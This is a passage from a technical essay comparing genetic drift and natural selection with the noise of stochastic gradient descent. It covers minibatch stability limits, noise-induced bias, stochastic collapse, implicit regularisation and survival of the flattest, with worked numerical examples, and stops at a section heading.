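The acceptance rule can take other forms. If mutations are equally likely in every direction and a fitter candidate is always more likely to survive, the direction of the average step approaches the gradient of fitness as the mutations become infinitely small. The basic proof assumes that the fitness function never changes, that the genome is a fixed number of continuous values, and that a parent competes with a single mutant. It extends to many mutations at once if the population mixes its genes thoroughly and the mutations are too small to affect one another. Real evolution doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions.

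Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic's *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* starts from biology instead. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, credits them with turning a population-genetics model into a class of evolutionary algorithms and proving that it becomes equivalent to SGD in a limit. They also compare flat minima with "survival of the flattest", an effect of high mutation rates in evolution. But Grimmer notes that their algorithms find a direction by random sampling and a greedy search, so the updates effectively treat all directions alike.

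### Where the small-mutation limit fails

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extends the earlier result to a parent with $M$ mutated offspring, the best of which replaces the parent unless the parent is better. For small mutations, the average path again follows the gradient, but step length does not depend on how steep the loss is. The distance covered per generation grows more slowly than the number of offspring. With five offspring, each generation goes about three times as far as with one but needs five times as many loss evaluations.

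This algorithm contains something very close to drift. A small mutation has one part along the gradient and another perpendicular to it, and to a first approximation only the part along the gradient affects the loss. The perpendicular part does not affect which offspring wins, so it survives or disappears with the rest of the mutation. By Millstein's definition, the algorithm samples perpendicular changes indiscriminately.

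Sideways changes still slow the search, because larger ones climb the walls of valleys in the loss. Whitelam estimates that with one offspring per generation, the algorithm is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

$$2\pi\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the curvatures in the different directions and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. If a million directions are equally curved, the factor is in the millions. If the $k$-th largest curvature is proportional to $k^{-1.3}$, at the steep end of the range that he cites for neural networks, the factor stays below about 25 however many parameters there are. He calls this a scaling argument and not a proof, because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which may not be true of real networks.

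The more serious limitation for the comparison with drift is that the theorem is least reliable near minima, where people who think that noise favours flat minima expect the noise to act. The approximation can fail unless the gradient is much larger than $\sigma$ times the largest curvature. In a valley with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it, a network on the valley floor at a distance $d$ from the lowest point has a gradient of $d$, so $d$ has to be much larger than $100\sigma$. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average loss of the genetic algorithm followed that of gradient descent until about the point where this condition predicts that they will diverge.

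### One notation for selection and learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, looks for a form that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms together. He starts from the fuller version of the Price equation, which does not assume perfect inheritance. If $w$ is fitness, scaled so that its average is 1, then

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + E(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

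The covariance term is the change caused by some variants becoming more common, and the other term is the change in the variants themselves, for example when offspring differ systematically from their parents.

The covariance equals the variance of $\theta$ times the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from $\theta$. Suppose that three equally common variants have $\theta$ values of 1, 2 and 3 and fitnesses of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The slope is 0.2 and the variance is 2/3, so selection raises the average by about 0.13, from 2 to 2.13. With many parameters, the slopes form a vector $f$, which Frank calls the force, and the variances and covariances form a matrix $M$, which he calls the metric. He collects other directed changes in a bias term $b$ and adds noise $\xi$:

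$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

These terms vary by algorithm. In plain SGD, the force is the downhill gradient, the metric is the learning rate, and there is no bias. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one, is an example of bias.

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the differences between variants shrink almost to zero. But selection depends on those differences. If the three variants above had values of 1.9, 2 and 2.1, and fitness rose with $\theta$ at the same rate, the variance would be a hundred times smaller and so would the response. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that selection moves the average of a normally distributed population along the fitness gradient multiplied by the population's covariance matrix, so there is no selection when the covariance is zero.

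A single network must therefore get its metric from somewhere else. In plain SGD, the engineer sets it by choosing the learning rate. The equation keeps its form, but $M$ no longer describes a population. Frank says that at this point the law is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". We can therefore write selection and SGD in the same notation even if they are different kinds of process.

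He also suggests that minibatches turn gradient descent into "a quasi-population method", since each update averages several gradients. But these gradients come from different examples at the same parameter values, whereas the members of an evolving population would have different parameter values.

### Grimmer's noise relation

Grimmer objects that we can use Frank's law to classify an algorithm without learning which evolutionary mechanisms could implement it. His main example is the noise term, because Frank adds it to complete the law and does not derive it from genetic drift.

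His own derivation starts from an old quarrel between Fisher, who thought of evolution as predictable selection in one large population, and Wright, who stressed small groups that wander by chance. Grimmer argues that if reproduction is asexual, the two pictures are equivalent. Take Fisher's large population and divide it into small groups. Each group has an average genotype and some spread around it, with variance $V_g$ in generation $g$. Mutation then adds variance $\mu^2$. The modeller decides how wide the groups in the next generation should be, and any spread that does not stay inside the groups must appear as differences between their averages. A simulation that follows one line of descent, or lineage, sees these differences as random jumps. To a first approximation, their variance is

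$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g),$$

where $I$ means that mutation is equally strong in every direction.

Suppose $V_g = 0.04$ and $\mu^2 = 0.01$ in some direction. If the modeller keeps the variance within groups at 0.04, the jumps have variance 0.01. If it rises to 0.05, the groups absorb all the new variation and the lineage does not jump. If it falls to 0.03, the jumps have variance 0.02. It cannot rise to 0.06, because the jumps would then have negative variance. The large population evolves in the same way in each possible case, so the amount of drift a lineage shows depends partly on how the modeller divides the population.

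Selection moves a population toward higher fitness in proportion to the population's variance, so the variance acts as the learning rate. Grimmer concludes that SGD and several relatives of Newton's method (which adjusts its steps to the curvature) become faithful simulations of evolution with added noise that obeys this relation. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, also needs a change to its momentum term.

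Grimmer has shown how to give gradient descent genetic drift by adding noise, but not that minibatch noise already is genetic drift. With a constant learning rate, $V_{g+1} = V_g$, so the added noise must have variance $\mu^2$ in every direction and at every point. Minibatch noise contributes a variance of $\eta^2 C(\theta)/B$ to each step, which depends on both the direction and the point $\theta$. We could let $V_g$ vary to satisfy the relation, but then the learning rate in any direction would have to fall whenever the noise there exceeded $\mu^2$ and rise whenever it was weaker, and plain SGD has no such rule.

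He criticizes the 2020 result as "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist" because its acceptance rule and its $\beta$, an inverse temperature, come from physics. This objection may be decisive for a biologist, but his own theorem leaves the same gap if we want to know about the noise in ordinary training.

### Noisy gradient descent is not always SGD

Critics have raised this point against the small-mutation proofs. The noise in SGD comes from averaging over a sample of the data, whereas in the proofs the gradient of the full fitness function is fixed and chance affects which mutations arise and survive. These two kinds of noise can behave very differently.

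Suppose each example's gradient is $a_1 z$ for one parameter and $a_2 z$ for another, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive constants and $z$ varies between examples with a mean of zero. The full gradient is then zero for both parameters. A minibatch's gradients are $a_1\bar z$ and $a_2\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of $z$ over the minibatch, so whenever SGD raises one parameter, it also raises the other. In the mutation model, a candidate that raises one parameter and lowers the other is as likely to arise as one that raises both. Because the full gradient is zero, the acceptance rule is equally likely to accept either candidate, and the two parameters change independently.

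The difference builds up over time. Suppose four examples have gradients of (2, 2), (0, 0), (−2, −2) and (0, 0) for the two parameters, whatever the parameters' values. With batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1, each parameter has a standard deviation of about 1.4 after a hundred steps, but the gap between them never changes, so SGD can move only along a line. If independent mutations moved each parameter by the same typical amount, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2, and the network could move anywhere in the plane.

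The critics also doubt that the gradient in these proofs means much. If mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient could give the average step a direction. Almost any local search would then count as equivalent to gradient descent. The limit of tiny steps also leaves out much of what makes SGD useful in practice, where it works well with quite large steps.

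Defenders reply that mutation and selection can also produce correlated changes. Fitness could be an average over many environments, of which a population meets only a sample, and this sampling would correlate changes in traits just as sampling examples correlates changes in parameters. Real mutations are also not equally likely in all directions. Defenders concede that the proofs do not show that the noise distribution or the step sizes match, but they regard both as minor details. Practitioners use many variants of SGD that change the steps, and defenders claim only that selection belongs to the same broad family.

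This is a reasonable defence of the claim that selection tends to climb a gradient, but it does not help with the question of noise, since it leaves open whether the noise differs. The suggestion about sampled environments is more useful, but it replaces the randomness of mutation and survival with that of a changing environment.

The table sets out the usual correspondences, with the point at which each breaks down.

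| In evolution | In SGD | What they share | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The network with its present parameters | Each has a set of values that can change and that affects how well it does | SGD overwrites the old values. No second individual survives or dies in its place |
| Population size | Batch size | Doubling either one halves the variance due to sampling | A larger batch still trains one network. With all the data in the batch the noise is zero, while any finite population that still varies can drift |
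| Mutation | Gradient noise | Both can produce change with no average direction | Selection tests a mutation after it arises. SGD takes every noisy step without a test |
| Fitness | The loss with its sign reversed | The slope of either gives the direction of improvement | Fitness concerns numbers of offspring. Giving everyone ten extra offspring weakens selection, but adding ten to the loss changes nothing in SGD |
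| Genetic variance | Learning rate | Both multiply the slope to give the size of the response | Selection uses up variance and mutation restores it. The engineer sets the learning rate |
| Environment in one generation | Minibatch | Each decides, for a time, which values do well | Many variants live through the same season, but only one network meets the minibatch |

### Drift or changing weather?

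If we compare the minibatch to an environment, we can argue that gradient noise is less like drift than like fluctuating selection, in which which traits are advantageous keeps changing with the environment. This argument applies Millstein's definitions to a case she does not discuss, so we first have to name the candidates.

Minibatch sampling is indiscriminate among the examples. But training changes the parameters, not the examples, so the candidates for selection, if there are any, are the nearby parameter settings the network could move to next. Once the minibatch is fixed, the differences between those settings matter, because the step goes in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on that minibatch. An example whose gradient opposes the average gradient moves the parameters in the wrong direction for the data set as a whole, but the new values are better for that example.

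A minibatch affects the candidates much as variable weather affects snails. It is drawn without regard to the candidates but then favours some over others, as a hot summer favours some snails. The sideways changes in Whitelam's genetic algorithm are different because they have almost no effect on which offspring wins.

Suppose 100 copies of a network start from almost the same parameters and train on the same sequence of minibatches. As long as the copies stay close together, their gradients are similar, so their average fluctuates about as much as a single copy does. Adding copies doesn't reduce these fluctuations, just as a larger population doesn't weaken fluctuating selection. If each copy drew its own minibatches, the fluctuations in the average would shrink as the number of copies grew, as genetic drift weakens in larger populations.

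The best reply begins from that last case. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, model a population in which every individual independently draws its own small environment in each generation. The individuals then reproduce in a Wright-Fisher model according to their fitness in the environments they drew. The separate draws largely average out, leaving extra noise that resembles drift. When selection is strong and mutation is rare, the population behaves roughly as if its size were

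$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \bar V/\bar f^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the population's average fitness and $\bar V$ is the average variance of a genotype's fitness across environments. A population of 128 with $\bar f = 1$ and $\bar V = 0.25$ behaves like one of about 102.

We can describe a minibatch in the same way, as $B$ copies of the network that each take a step on one example before we average their parameters. The result is exactly the ordinary SGD update, and its noise variance falls as $1/B$. On this description, batch size works like population size, and the selection acting on each copy becomes something like drift in the average.

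The reply explains why comparing batch size to population size works as well as it does, but I don't think it shows that gradient noise is drift on Millstein's account.

In Ferretti and colleagues' model, an individual does well or badly because of how its genotype suits the environment it drew. Millstein would call that selection, as she would with the dark moths that happened to land on light trees. Also, the copies of the network are imaginary, and we average them instead of letting them compete, so none leaves more descendants than another.

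Ferretti and colleagues compare their population only to a variant of minibatch training. They describe a classifier that learns from two domains, or sources of data with different regularities. One weak feature is useful in both domains, and each domain has a strong feature that is useless in the other. They argue that if every minibatch comes from a single domain, the fluctuations push the classifier towards the shared feature. If the programmer mixes the data first, as ordinary shuffling does, each minibatch looks much like the whole and this push disappears. In their evolutionary simulations of 128 individuals, separate environments produced more generalists, which did moderately well everywhere, but lower average fitness. Whether chance had such an effect depended on how the environments were distributed among individuals, and the effect was clearest in populations of intermediate size.

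Brandon's definition leads to a different conclusion about SGD because it counts any sampling error as drift. If a training step counts as an outcome of sampling at all, every noisy step involves drift. This makes the resemblance easy to establish but not very informative. The definition does not distinguish the two parameters that SGD always moves together from the two that mutation moves independently, since both pairs depart from expectation.

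## How can noise with no direction favour some solutions over others?

Gradient noise averages to zero at each step, so any preference it creates has to build up over many steps. Theorists have proposed several ways this could happen. In some, the network leaves certain parameter values sooner than others, which is the differential persistence that Arthur's cumulative selection requires. In others, the noise, or simply the use of different examples in turn, acts like an extra slope in the loss.

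### Minima that SGD cannot stay in

Suppose a network has one parameter and a minimum at $\theta = 0$ that fits every training example perfectly. Example $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12 h_i\theta^2$, where $h_i$ is its curvature. Every example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so SGD would stay there if it landed exactly on it. In practice it lands slightly off, and we need to know whether the distance then shrinks or grows.

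Suppose two such minima, one even and one uneven, both have a mean curvature of 1. In the even minimum, every example has curvature 1. In the uneven minimum, one example in five has curvature 5 and the others have 0, so the variance is 4. A step on a minibatch with average curvature $h_B$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, every step in the even minimum halves the distance.

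In the uneven minimum with batches of one, four steps in five do nothing. The other multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the parameter overshoots and lands half as far again on the opposite side. Each step therefore multiplies the mean squared distance by $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1.5^2 = 1.25$. In general, if $\bar h$ is the mean curvature, $s^2$ is the variance of the curvatures, and we draw the examples independently, the factor is

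$$(1-\eta\bar h)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B} = 0.25 + 0.25\,\frac{s^2}{B}.$$

For the uneven minimum, this value is 1.25 with batches of one and 0.5 with batches of four, so SGD leaves the minimum in the first case and settles there in the second. Full-batch training depends only on the mean curvature, so it behaves the same way at both minima.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, derived this condition for networks with many parameters. They call the largest average curvature the sharpness and $s$ the non-uniformity. Their condition implies that sharpness is at most $2/\eta$ and, when a minibatch is a small part of the data, that non-uniformity is at most about $\sqrt{B}/\eta$. A minimum can meet both limits and still repel SGD. The uneven minimum has $s = 2$, which equals the limit for a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5.

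They tested the limits on small image classifiers, most of them trained on only about 1,000 images. In one test, full-batch training at a learning rate of 0.1 reached a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. At that learning rate, the limit on non-uniformity is about 10 for batches of one, 20 for batches of four and 100 for batches of 100. When they switched to SGD, the network left the minimum with batches of one and four but stayed there with batches of 100, as predicted.

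Smaller batches also led to flatter minima. The theory does not predict this directly, because batch size affects only the limit on non-uniformity. But sharpness and non-uniformity were correlated in these networks, so excluding highly non-uniform minima also excluded sharp ones. Wu and colleagues observed this correlation, but their theory does not explain it.

The filter is weak unless batches are small. In the uneven minimum, the highest learning rate at which the mean squared distance does not grow is 0.4 for batches of one, 1 for batches of four, about 1.8 for batches of 32 and 2 for the full batch. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) finds in general that smaller batches can only lower the limit, and that at moderate batch sizes the limit is already very close to the full-batch limit. It also proves that SGD has the same limit as a procedure that takes a single-example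 step with a probability of roughly $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. With batches of four in the uneven minimum and a learning rate of 0.5, this procedure multiplies the mean squared distance by $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 1.25 = 0.5$ per step, as before.

With many parameters, noise can also make the limit much stricter. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that if a minimum is stable for SGD in this sense, the trace of its Hessian is at most $2/\eta$. In full-batch training, that limit applies only to the largest curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1, both limits are 20. A minimum with 100 directions of curvature 1 is therefore easily stable for full-batch training, but its trace is 100, five times the limit for SGD. The trace limit must loosen for large batches, since full-batch training is the extreme case and doesn't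 limit the trace.

This mechanism is an all-or-nothing form of differential persistence. It removes unstable minima but does not favour the flatter of two stable ones. Wu and colleagues' full-batch runs ended close to the sharpest stable minima. At a learning rate of 0.1, where the limit is 20, the average sharpness was 19.6 on one set of images and 19.8 on another.

### Lingering where the noise is weak

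The noise may be stronger at some parameter values than at others with the same loss. Theorists usually study this with a stochastic differential equation, which replaces the separate steps of SGD with continuous random motion. This approximation may or may not model real training well.

We measure time so that one step takes $\eta$. One step has a mean of $-\eta\nabla L$ and a covariance of $\eta^2 C(\theta)/B$, so the mean per unit of time is $-\nabla L$ and the covariance per unit of time is $\eta C(\theta)/B$. This gives

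$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2D(\theta)}\,dW, \qquad D(\theta) = \frac{\eta\, C(\theta)}{2B}.$$

Here $W$ is mathematical Brownian motion, whose change over a short time $dt$ has mean zero and variance $dt$. The diffusion $D$ is half the noise variance per unit of time.

We can also follow the probability density $p$ of finding the network at each point. With one parameter, it obeys the Fokker-Planck equation:

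$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big(L'(\theta)\,p\big) + \frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\big(D(\theta)\,p\big).$$

Where the loss is level, $L' = 0$ and the first term disappears. If the network cannot leave the level region, the density stops changing once $Dp$ is the same everywhere. Then $p$ is proportional to $1/D$, so the time the network spends in a place is inversely proportional to the noise variance there.

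A random walk along a row of ten positions shows how. Suppose the walker moves with probability 0.4 per step at positions 1 to 5, and with probability 0.1 at positions 6 to 10. It is equally likely to try left or right, and it stays put if a move would take it off the end. In the long run, it must cross from 5 to 6 as often as from 6 to 5. A walker at position 5 is four times as likely to move as one at position 6, so it must be at position 6 four times as often. It therefore spends 80 per cent of its time at positions 6 to 10, even though it is always equally likely to try left or right.

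The Fokker-Planck equation shows how strong this tendency is compared with the loss. Expanding the last term produces $\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}(D'p)$, which has the same form as the loss term. A change in the noise from place to place therefore acts like a slope of

$$D'(\theta) = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,C'(\theta).$$

This effect is called noise-induced bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of ten and a gradient variance that rises by 1 per unit of $\theta$, it is equivalent to a slope of 0.005 in the loss, so an equal and opposite slope would cancel it. The bias therefore matters mainly where the loss is nearly level, such as along valley floors. It also acts slowly. If the gradient variance is about 1, the same settings give each step a variance of 0.001, so $\theta$ takes about a thousand steps to wander a typical distance of 1.

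Networks accumulate where the noise is weaker because they leave noisier places faster. The comparison with a slope is only loose. Away from any boundary, each step a network takes on level loss has a mean of zero, so the network does not, on average, move towards the quieter side.

SGD has this bias because it calculates the gradient at the point the network is about to leave, so the noise there sets the size of the step. Slow movement alone would not produce the bias. If the gaps between positions, rather than the positions themselves, determined how often the walker moved, a difficult gap would slow movement equally in both directions, and the walker would spend equal time everywhere.

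*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites a related result by Jeff HaoChen and colleagues: noise that depends on the parameters favours minima with smaller variance, while Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not. With several parameters, the simple $1/D$ rule also holds only if the noise at each point is equally strong in all directions, and minibatch noise usually isn't. Within these limits, noise-induced bias is the clearest case of differential persistence, since the network stays longer in some places only because the noise there is weak.

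### Collapse onto simpler networks

Under the $1/D$ rule, the density can concentrate at a value of $\theta$ where the noise disappears. Suppose that on level loss $D$ is proportional to $\theta^2$ near zero. The density is then proportional to $1/\theta^2$, and the area under that curve is infinite near zero, so no ordinary distribution fits and the density concentrates at $\theta = 0$. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse and argue that neural networks have many places where it can happen.

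One such place is where a neuron is dead, with its incoming and outgoing weights both zero. Take a neuron that outputs $w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$ for an input $x$, where $\sigma(0) = 0$. The gradient for $w_2$ contains the factor $\sigma(w_1x)$, and the gradient for $w_1$ contains the factor $w_2$. When both weights are zero, both factors are zero for every example, so no minibatch can change either weight. Similarly, if two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every example gives them identical gradients, so SGD can never separate them. Chen and colleagues call these places invariant sets.

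A network in an invariant set stays there, but random starting weights will not put it there, so we also need to explain why a nearby network would move towards the set. Suppose the loss at $\theta = 0$ has a curvature of −6 on half the examples and 5 on the other half. The mean curvature is −0.5, so the training loss has a local maximum at $\theta = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch training multiplies the network's distance from $\theta = 0$ by 1.05 at each step, and after 100 steps the network is about 130 times as far away as when it started.

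With batches of one, each step multiplies the network's distance from the top of the hill by either 1.6 or 0.5, so one step of each multiplies it by 0.8. After 50 of each, the distance is about 0.000014 times what it was, so SGD has pulled the network to the top. The average distance over all possible runs still grows by 5 per cent per step, but only because a few rare runs go extremely far. With batches of four, the noise is weaker, and the distance in a typical run grows by about 1 per cent per step.

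The size of a multiplicative change over many steps depends on the average logarithm of the factors, which is lower than the logarithm of their average. For the stochastic differential equation with one parameter, Chen and colleagues show that the network collapses onto an invariant point at zero if

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0,$$

provided that $D''(0)$ is positive. The first term is negative on a hilltop, and the second measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from it. In the example with batches of one, the sum is about $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$. With many parameters, they have only a sufficient condition. They credit Liu Ziyin and colleagues with the earlier observation that SGD can converge to saddle points (flat points from which the loss falls in some directions) or even to local maxima.

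By Wu and colleagues' mean-square standard, the hilltop is unstable because each step multiplies the mean squared distance by about 1.4. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a standard closer to what a typical run does. A minimum counts as stable if SGD can converge near it with positive probability, and the criterion for this is that a number $\lambda$ is negative. With one parameter, this means that the logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies the distance is negative on average. Which minima count as stable therefore depends partly on whether we care about the average over runs or about most runs.

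Chen and colleagues illustrate collapse with a loss that has two valleys separated by a hill, and noise proportional to the distance from the hilltop. With weak noise, simulated runs gather around the two minima. Above a noise level of about 1.7, the theory predicts that all runs will collapse onto the hilltop, and in simulations at 2.5 they did. In the talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* (2023), Ganguli, one of the researchers, compares this to a mountain with a very cold top. The slope pushes a particle away from the top, but the heat below knocks it around until it reaches the cold place again, where it stays.

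They then looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, several layers contained large groups of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly the same. In VGG-16, the grouping began where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that training was not using the extra capacity. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts.

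These experiments do not show that noise was responsible. All the networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and can itself draw neurons towards zero or towards each other. Reducing the batch size should have the same effect as raising the learning rate, because $D$ contains $\eta/B$, but changing the batch size produced no simple trend. Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling without replacement and random changes to the images may explain this. They found more collapse when they made more labels wrong at random, which increases the noise at a fixed learning rate, but wrong labels also change the average gradient.

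Collapse can worsen the training loss. Ganguli explains that points with duplicated neurons are saddle points, and that the network could fit the training data better if the neurons specialised. For a simple linear network, Chen and colleagues prove that SGD fails to learn any regularity in the data whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the size of the noise. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 2$, the threshold is 0.2. They also conjecture that the average strength learned matches the result of noiseless training with a penalty on large weights. If so, a deterministic rule could reproduce the average result.

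Collapse resembles the loss of an allele, because sampling cannot restore a lost allele any more than SGD can revive a dead neuron. But there are three differences:

- Even weak drift eventually carries a neutral allele to 0 or 1. Weak gradient noise does not cause collapse when the loss slopes away from the invariant set.
- An allele can be lost completely within one generation. Under the usual mathematics, a neuron only gets closer and closer to being dead.
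- A lost allele does not return when the population grows. Lowering the learning rate can turn an attracting invariant set into a repelling one, and a nearly dead neuron then recovers, though more slowly the closer it came.

Collapse is the extreme case of differential persistence. The network leaves noisy places quickly but never leaves places without noise, so it can end up in a noiseless place even when a noisy one has lower loss.

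### An extra slope from finite steps

Suppose a network has one parameter, $\theta$, and two training examples with losses of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $-\tfrac12\theta^2$. The average loss is zero everywhere, so full-batch training never changes $\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, the first example multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. Using each example once therefore multiplies $\theta$ by 0.99, in either order. Repeated passes move $\theta$ towards 0, where both gradients are zero, even though the average loss is flat and nothing random affects the result.

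Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the general version. They consider one epoch, or pass through the data, in which SGD uses each example once. After two steps with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the second gradient differs slightly from its value at the starting point, because the first step has moved the parameters. These small differences depend on the order of the minibatches. Averaged over all orders, they leave a systematic effect: the mean path of SGD stays close to the smooth downhill path on a modified loss,

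$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\,\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C(\theta).$$

The term with $\|\nabla L\|^2$ penalises steep places and is also present in full-batch training. The last term comes from minibatching. It penalises places where the gradients vary more from example to example, because the trace of $C$ is the sum of the variances of the single-example gradients. Researchers call such an effect implicit regularisation because it acts like a penalty that the engineer did not write into the loss.

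The modified loss slopes towards places where the examples agree, and the network moves down that slope, so this is not differential persistence. The effect also does not require chance. Smith and colleagues show that a single run of SGD follows the modified loss with the same accuracy if it goes through the minibatches in any fixed order and then in reverse.

To test whether finite steps or the noise scale mattered more, they trained an image classifier with $n$ small updates on each minibatch, each with a learning rate of $\eta/n$, instead of one large update. This leaves the noise almost unchanged but divides the extra terms by $n$. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent with ordinary SGD to 88.8 per cent with $n = 16$, although training used 16 times as many updates. In another experiment, they used a low learning rate and added the extra penalty to the loss. This raised test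 accuracy, and the best penalty strength, 1/64, equalled the best learning rate for ordinary training.

The formula is less well supported at these settings because its derivation requires $N\eta/B$ to be small, which the researchers call "an extreme approximation". With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, $N\eta/B$ is about 24. The experiments support the claim that finite steps matter, but they cannot show that the terms left out of the formula are unimportant.

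A related effect occurs with label noise, where the engineer randomly alters the correct answers at each step. Chen and colleagues report that Guy Blanc and colleagues, and later Alex Damian and colleagues, proved that SGD with label noise implicitly penalises the trace of the Hessian near connected sets of minima.

The earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with zero loss wherever $ab = 1$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step we change the target from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$, and write $r = ab - 1 - \varepsilon$ for the error. The update changes $a$ to $a - \eta r b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta r a$, so

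$$a^2 - b^2 \quad\text{becomes}\quad (1-\eta^2r^2)(a^2-b^2).$$

At modest learning rates, any error, positive or negative, shrinks the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$. Without label noise, the error vanishes once the network fits the data, and the gap stops shrinking. With label noise of $\varepsilon = \pm 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap keeps shrinking by at least about 0.25 per cent per step, so it halves in fewer than 280 steps. A network that starts at $a = 2$, $b = 0.5$ ends up fluctuating around $a = b = 1$, and the trace $a^2 + b^2$ falls from 4.25 to about 2. Chen and colleagues derive the same law in continuous time.

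The network moves steadily towards flatter solutions, because the gap shrinks at every step with a nonzero error. The same would happen if $\varepsilon$ strictly alternated between 0.5 and −0.5. The flatter network predicts no better, since it still computes essentially the same function.

### Survival of the flattest

A newer theory brings the stability limit and the extra slope together. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, imagine many runs of the same training with different minibatches, and follow the mean $m$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of their parameters. They find that the mean moves downhill on an effective loss,

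$$L_{\text{eff}}(m) = L(m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma H(m)\big),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The second term is the extra loss from being spread out around the mean, and it is larger where the curvature is higher. The mean therefore moves away from sharply curved places, even at a small cost in the ordinary loss.

In their equations, the spread becomes unstable when the curvature reaches $2/\eta$, which the usual stochastic differential equation does not show. Differences in curvature between minibatches lower this limit, as in the uneven minimum. In tests on groups of small networks, the theory predicted the mean path better than a theory without noise, but it failed where the distribution of the parameters was far from Gaussian. Stochastic collapse may well be such a case, because in the hilltop example the average distance grows while nearly every run collapses.

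Evolution has a similar effect, which Claus Wilke and colleagues described in 2001 and which biologists call survival of the flattest. When mutation is frequent, a genotype's success depends on how well its mutants do as well as on how fast it reproduces itself. Suppose a fast genotype has three offspring, and every mutation is fatal to it. A robust genotype has two offspring, and only a quarter of its mutations are fatal, while the rest have no effect. If each offspring has $U$ new mutations on average, following a Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of surviving offspring are

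$$3e^{-U} \quad\text{and}\quad 2e^{-U/4}.$$

At $U = 0.1$, these are about 2.7 and 2.0, so the fast genotype wins. At $U = 1$, they are about 1.1 and 1.6, so the robust one wins. The two values are equal at about $U = 0.54$.

Both effects favour flat places, where small changes do little harm, and both can favour a flat place over a better but sharper one. But in evolution the two lineages exist together, and one leaves more descendants than the other. This differential reproduction meets Lewontin's conditions. The runs that make up Schmid and Murray's distribution are alternatives that do not compete, and none of them leaves descendants, whatever its loss.

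### Noise that favours sharpness, and noise that delays the end

Undirected noise can also favour sharper minima. Zhang and Martiniani (2024), in *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, studied a simple physical model in which spheres repel each other when they overlap and the total energy is the loss. At each step, one version of SGD pushes apart a random subset of the overlapping pairs, while the other moves a random subset of the spheres, each down its full energy gradient. The average step is the same in both.

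In dense packings, where some overlap is unavoidable, smaller batches led to flatter minima in the version that samples pairs and to sharper minima in the version that samples spheres. Sampling pairs is closer to ordinary minibatching, because each step then reduces a randomly chosen part of the energy. The form of the noise affected which arrangements the system reached, but not the density at which overlap became unavoidable, which approached about 64 per cent in both versions and in full-batch descent. These simulations of spheres do not show how large the difference would be in a neural network, but they do rule out a general law that noise leads to flatness.

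Sclocchi and colleagues doubt that a preference for broad minima is the main effect of noise in neural networks. They trained classifiers with a loss that reaches exactly zero once every example is classified correctly by a set margin, and training stopped at that point. More noise made training take longer. Above a certain noise level, training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) was roughly proportional to the noise scale, and the weights moved further from their starting values.

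In a perceptron, a very simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, noise enlarges weights that have nothing to do with the task. These disturb the perceptron's answers, so the useful weights must grow larger before every example is classified correctly by the required margin. In a fully connected network that barely changes its internal features, training time grew roughly as the number of training examples to the power 1.3, so doubling the data multiplied it by about 2.5.

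In this account, noise changes the solution by delaying the end of training. It makes the examples harder to fit, so training to reduce the loss increases the useful weights further before it stops. The noise does not add a slope towards flat places or make the network spend more time at some solutions than at others.

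## Does a network generalise worse when the noise is removed or changed?

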